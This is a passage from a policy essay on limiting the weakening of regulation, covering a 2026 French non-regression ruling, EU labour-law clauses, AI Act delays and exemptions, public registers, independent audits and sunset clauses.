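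On 2 March 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2026), annulled the minister's order because the ministry could not show that protection would stay equivalent. According to the government's own inventory, most French lakes and ponds cover less than a hectare, so the exemption could have applied to a large share of new projects. The ministry argued that other rules still protected wetlands. The court replied that those rules did not cover all the wetlands affected and had already existed when the government added the conditions in 2021.

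The clause has a large gap because another law can override it, as the Conseil d'État explains in *Environment*, its summary of the ruling. *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole* (David, 2026) reports that Parliament gave final approval to a farm law on 21 July, less than five months after the ruling. The French nature protection society (SNPN) complains in *BGZH* (2026) that this law makes artificial reservoirs easier to create and bypasses the court's decision. Because of the clause, the change at least had to go to an open vote.

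The wording of a clause matters too. Many EU labour laws forbid governments from using them as a reason to lower workers' protection. *How has the Court of Justice changed its management and approach* (2018) explains that a national change breaches such a clause only if it is linked to carrying out the EU law and significantly reduces workers' overall protection. A government can avoid meeting the first condition by presenting the cut as a separate policy. In a case about fixed-term contracts, the EU's top court also held that workers could not rely directly on the clause in national courts.

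The AI Act has a similar clause for the Commission's power to limit duties that overlap with product laws. If judges followed the French approach, the Commission would have to prove that protection stayed equivalent. If they followed the labour cases, the Commission could offset a loss for one group with a gain for another. EU law also makes it hard for campaign groups to challenge such acts directly.

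A non-regression clause can also limit exemptions that depend only on size. In *The government must ensure that all projects having a significant impact*, the Conseil d'État objected to a decree that exempted small projects from environmental assessment even if their location or features made them harmful. It gave the government nine months to revise the criteria. AI laws also use size as a rough guide to risk. For example, California and New York use a $500 million revenue test for their fullest duties.

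#### Evaluation before a delay

Before postponing a duty, a government could publish estimates of how much harm the duty would prevent and how long companies really need, and explain what will protect people in the meantime. Such an evaluation would have helped settle a dispute about the EU's postponement. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), called the proposed changes "calibration, not capitulation" and argued that strong enforcement would have taken years to develop anyway. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, said of the final law that a delay "is not a solution". An evaluation could have established which countries had a working authority and how many providers were ready to comply.

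There is little evidence that such evaluations change decisions, and governments often lack the information for them. According to the OECD, 21 of its 38 members, which are mostly rich countries, do not check whether regulations achieve their objectives when reviewing them. The EU also did not have time for an evaluation in 2026, but it could have started one earlier, because the standards bodies had already missed their deadline in August 2025.

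#### Public registers

A register helps people outside government find systems that providers may have misclassified. It is cheap, and it works even if a rejected job applicant never looks at it, because a journalist or a rights body can check it for her. The EU could improve its register of exempt systems by restoring the two items it deleted.

Public reports on toxic chemicals helped Ohio officials target inspections, but such reports can make a fall in pollution look larger than it is when factories stop filing them. A register therefore works best alongside random audits.

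#### Independent audits

For most of the exposed duties, the firm controls the proof of its own compliance, and audits address this weakness. In Burnat and Davidson's model, strong enough audit rights work even if customers cannot change vendor. Their equations imply that preventing all harm in the worked example would require audits to put more than twice as much pressure on the vendor as its own documents do. The exact ratio means little outside the model, but the result illustrates that audits can replace pressure customers cannot apply.

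Real-world evidence on audits varies with who the auditor works for. Government inspectors in California reduced injuries, while auditors paid by companies often missed weak controls. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading each audit on who does it, what it runs on and how strong its evidence is, so that buyers and insurers can tell strong audits from weak ones. Logs that reveal tampering would raise the evidence grade.

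The EU's 2026 amendment contains a promising model for the few systems that fall under the AI Office and need an outside assessment. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but has less power to reward leniency.

Audits of frontier developers would have to cover the safety framework as well as the model. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would pass a company that followed a weak one. A waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect would give auditors and officials time to object.

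Liability for actual harm is a useful backup because it does not depend on audits, but it helps only if victims can connect the harm to the system.

#### Expiry dates for exemptions

*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, by Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, distinguishes rules that expire unless legislators renew them from rules that legislators only have to review. Expiry is the stronger option for an exemption, because the companies that benefit from it have to persuade legislators to renew it.

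Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws in his study had expired, contrary to the common belief that governments nearly always renew them. He found much less support for the idea that temporary laws help legislators learn from experience. An expiry date therefore seems to be a good way to end an exemption, but it is a poor substitute for evaluating one.

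The AI Act already ends the exemption in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A similar date for private employers would stop a hiring program first sold in November 2027 from staying exempt indefinitely and give its provider more than two years to prepare.

The Commission's power to limit duties for AI in products lasts five years from July 2026, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. If the power instead expired by default, the Commission would have to win support for keeping it, at a time when legislators could see how the Commission had used it.
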